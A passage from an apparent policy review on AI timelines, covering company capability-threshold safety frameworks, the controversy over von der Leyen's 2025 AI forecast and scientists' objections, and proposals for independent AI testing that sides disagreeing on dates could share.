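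Governments may not have responded to past milestones because the milestones weren't important enough to justify a new policy, or because nobody had promised to do anything. If the second explanation is right, triggers need firmer commitments behind them. A promised review may not be enough, as the unfunded work on the Thames suggests. A government could commit in advance to a cheap response, such as publishing a new assessment within 60 days and releasing money for more testing, while keeping the expensive decisions open.

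AI companies have gone further than governments in tying action to what models can do. Sarma and colleagues describe safety frameworks in which leading companies strengthen their protections when a model shows a specified dangerous ability, whatever the year. Two executives can agree to such a rule even if one expects transformative AI in 2027 and the other in 2045.

Companies that tie protections to a capability threshold still can't ignore dates, because the protections have to be ready when a model crosses it. Suppose a company needs 18 months to secure its computers against a hostile state, and its next model could have the dangerous ability in six months. The work should have begun a year ago. An executive who expects slow progress may not approve the money in time, and so can still disagree with one who expects fast progress about what to do this year.

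A company that sets its own thresholds and runs its own tests has a financial reason to find that its model hasn't crossed them. The review calls for long-term funding for testing outside the companies. It also calls for the companies to measure how much of their own research is being automated by AI, in a form they could share. Each company may be reluctant to publish such figures alone, for fear of competitors and regulators, so the review suggests an industry agreement or one arranged by government. It also says that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities appear in the late 2020s.

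### A European date

In May 2025, the president of the European Commission cited a changed AI forecast while arguing for a more flexible EU budget. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, von der Leyen (2025) recalled that when officials negotiated the current budget, they thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said. The Union had committed 90 percent of the money from the start, and the built-in flexibility was worth less than 4 percent of the total.

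In November, 73 scientists from Europe, the United Kingdom and North America asked her to withdraw the statement, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). The Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces part of their letter, which says that the Commission, after a lengthy process, disclosed that it had relied on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The scientists called these statements marketing. The National (2025) reported that they also accused the Commission of relying on technology executives in a way that could weaken its ability to regulate their companies.

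The scientists had good reason to object to those sources. Under the American earthquake procedure, the heads of AI companies would count as proponents. Their views should be heard because they see unreleased models, but someone without a stake in the answer has to evaluate those views. The AI Impacts survey was also available, though its threshold was much higher than von der Leyen's "approach human reasoning". Her phrase is so vague that people could argue indefinitely about whether AI met it in 2026.

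According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year. The spokesperson said that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested and that planning must prepare for different scenarios. This is a better argument than the one in the speech, because the case for a flexible budget does not depend on the date. The next budget starts in 2028, so if AI had reached human reasoning in 2026, the new flexibility would have come two years too late. Officials need flexibility because they don't know when human-level AI will arrive, and the 24-year shift in the expected date over about five years is good evidence of that uncertainty.

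In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) argue that the speech was part of a wider problem. When the two wrote, more than 200 scientists and scholars had already signed the letter. Shrishak and Birhane quote a plan in which the Commission expects the next generation of models to bring a leap towards artificial general intelligence, and a strategy in which it asks organisations to consider AI whenever they make strategic or policy decisions. On spending and energy use, they report that the Commission's own generative AI project will cost about €7 million over three years and that the Union wants to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years. Data centres already used 22 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2024.

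These costs deserve scrutiny whatever one thinks about timing, but Shrishak and Birhane don't show how much of the spending depends on a belief in early arrival. The Union might want more data centres for the AI that already exists. Shrishak and Birhane also advise policymakers to stop using terms such as "AGI" and "superintelligence", which could do harm if it stopped officials from preparing for early arrival. Researchers as well as company leaders think early arrival is credible. Those in the AI Impacts survey gave even high-level machine intelligence a 10 percent chance by 2027, so an official who planned only for a late date would make the same mistake as the mayor who ignores the volcano.

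### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on dates

People who disagree as sharply as the Commission and its critics may still want some of the same policies. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without resolving their deeper disagreement. This approach suits disputes that are unlikely to be settled soon but involve an urgent practical problem. Stix and Maas credit such agreements with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

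They were writing about a divide between people who work on present harms, such as biased algorithms, and people who worry about far more capable AI in the future. Timing is only part of that divide. The two groups may also differ over what counts as evidence, how much uncertainty is acceptable before acting, and whether today's policies will still matter when the technology has changed. Still, disputed dates meet both conditions, because the dispute may last until the event and some preparations can't wait that long.

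Stix and Maas argue that divided experts lose influence because politicians start to treat them as rival interest groups. In 2003, a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley over nanotechnology helped reduce their field to a caricature. Biologists did better in 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California and set shared standards for recombinant DNA research. Scientists who agreed on concrete policy goals also helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting ballistic missile defences.

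Three chosen cases can't show that unity caused the successes, and the missile treaty also depended on two governments wanting it. Unity also does harm if it hides a disagreement that officials need to know about. Experts can avoid this by signing a joint recommendation and publishing their separate forecasts beside it.

Forecasts have also moved earlier, which makes agreement easier. Ord cites the AI policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that people with "long" timelines used to see no sign of human-level AI within 30 years, whereas many now expect it in 10 or 20. Even those timelines leave little time to spare for a measure that takes ten years to set up.

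Independent testing of AI is probably the best candidate for agreement between people who disagree about timing. RTÉ reported that the scientists who wrote to von der Leyen asked her to evaluate the marketing claims for AI products diligently and to seek impartial evidence. Sarma and colleagues, who take early arrival seriously, want governments to fund testing outside the AI companies. Both groups could support the same laboratory, the scientists to expose exaggerated claims and Sarma and colleagues to get early warning of dangerous abilities.

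The two sides would probably disagree again when the results came in. A sceptic could dismiss a high score as success on an artificial test, and someone who feared early arrival could blame a low one on testers who hadn't tried hard enough. The laboratory could limit these arguments by asking both sides to approve the tasks, the pass mark and the first response before anyone sees a score.
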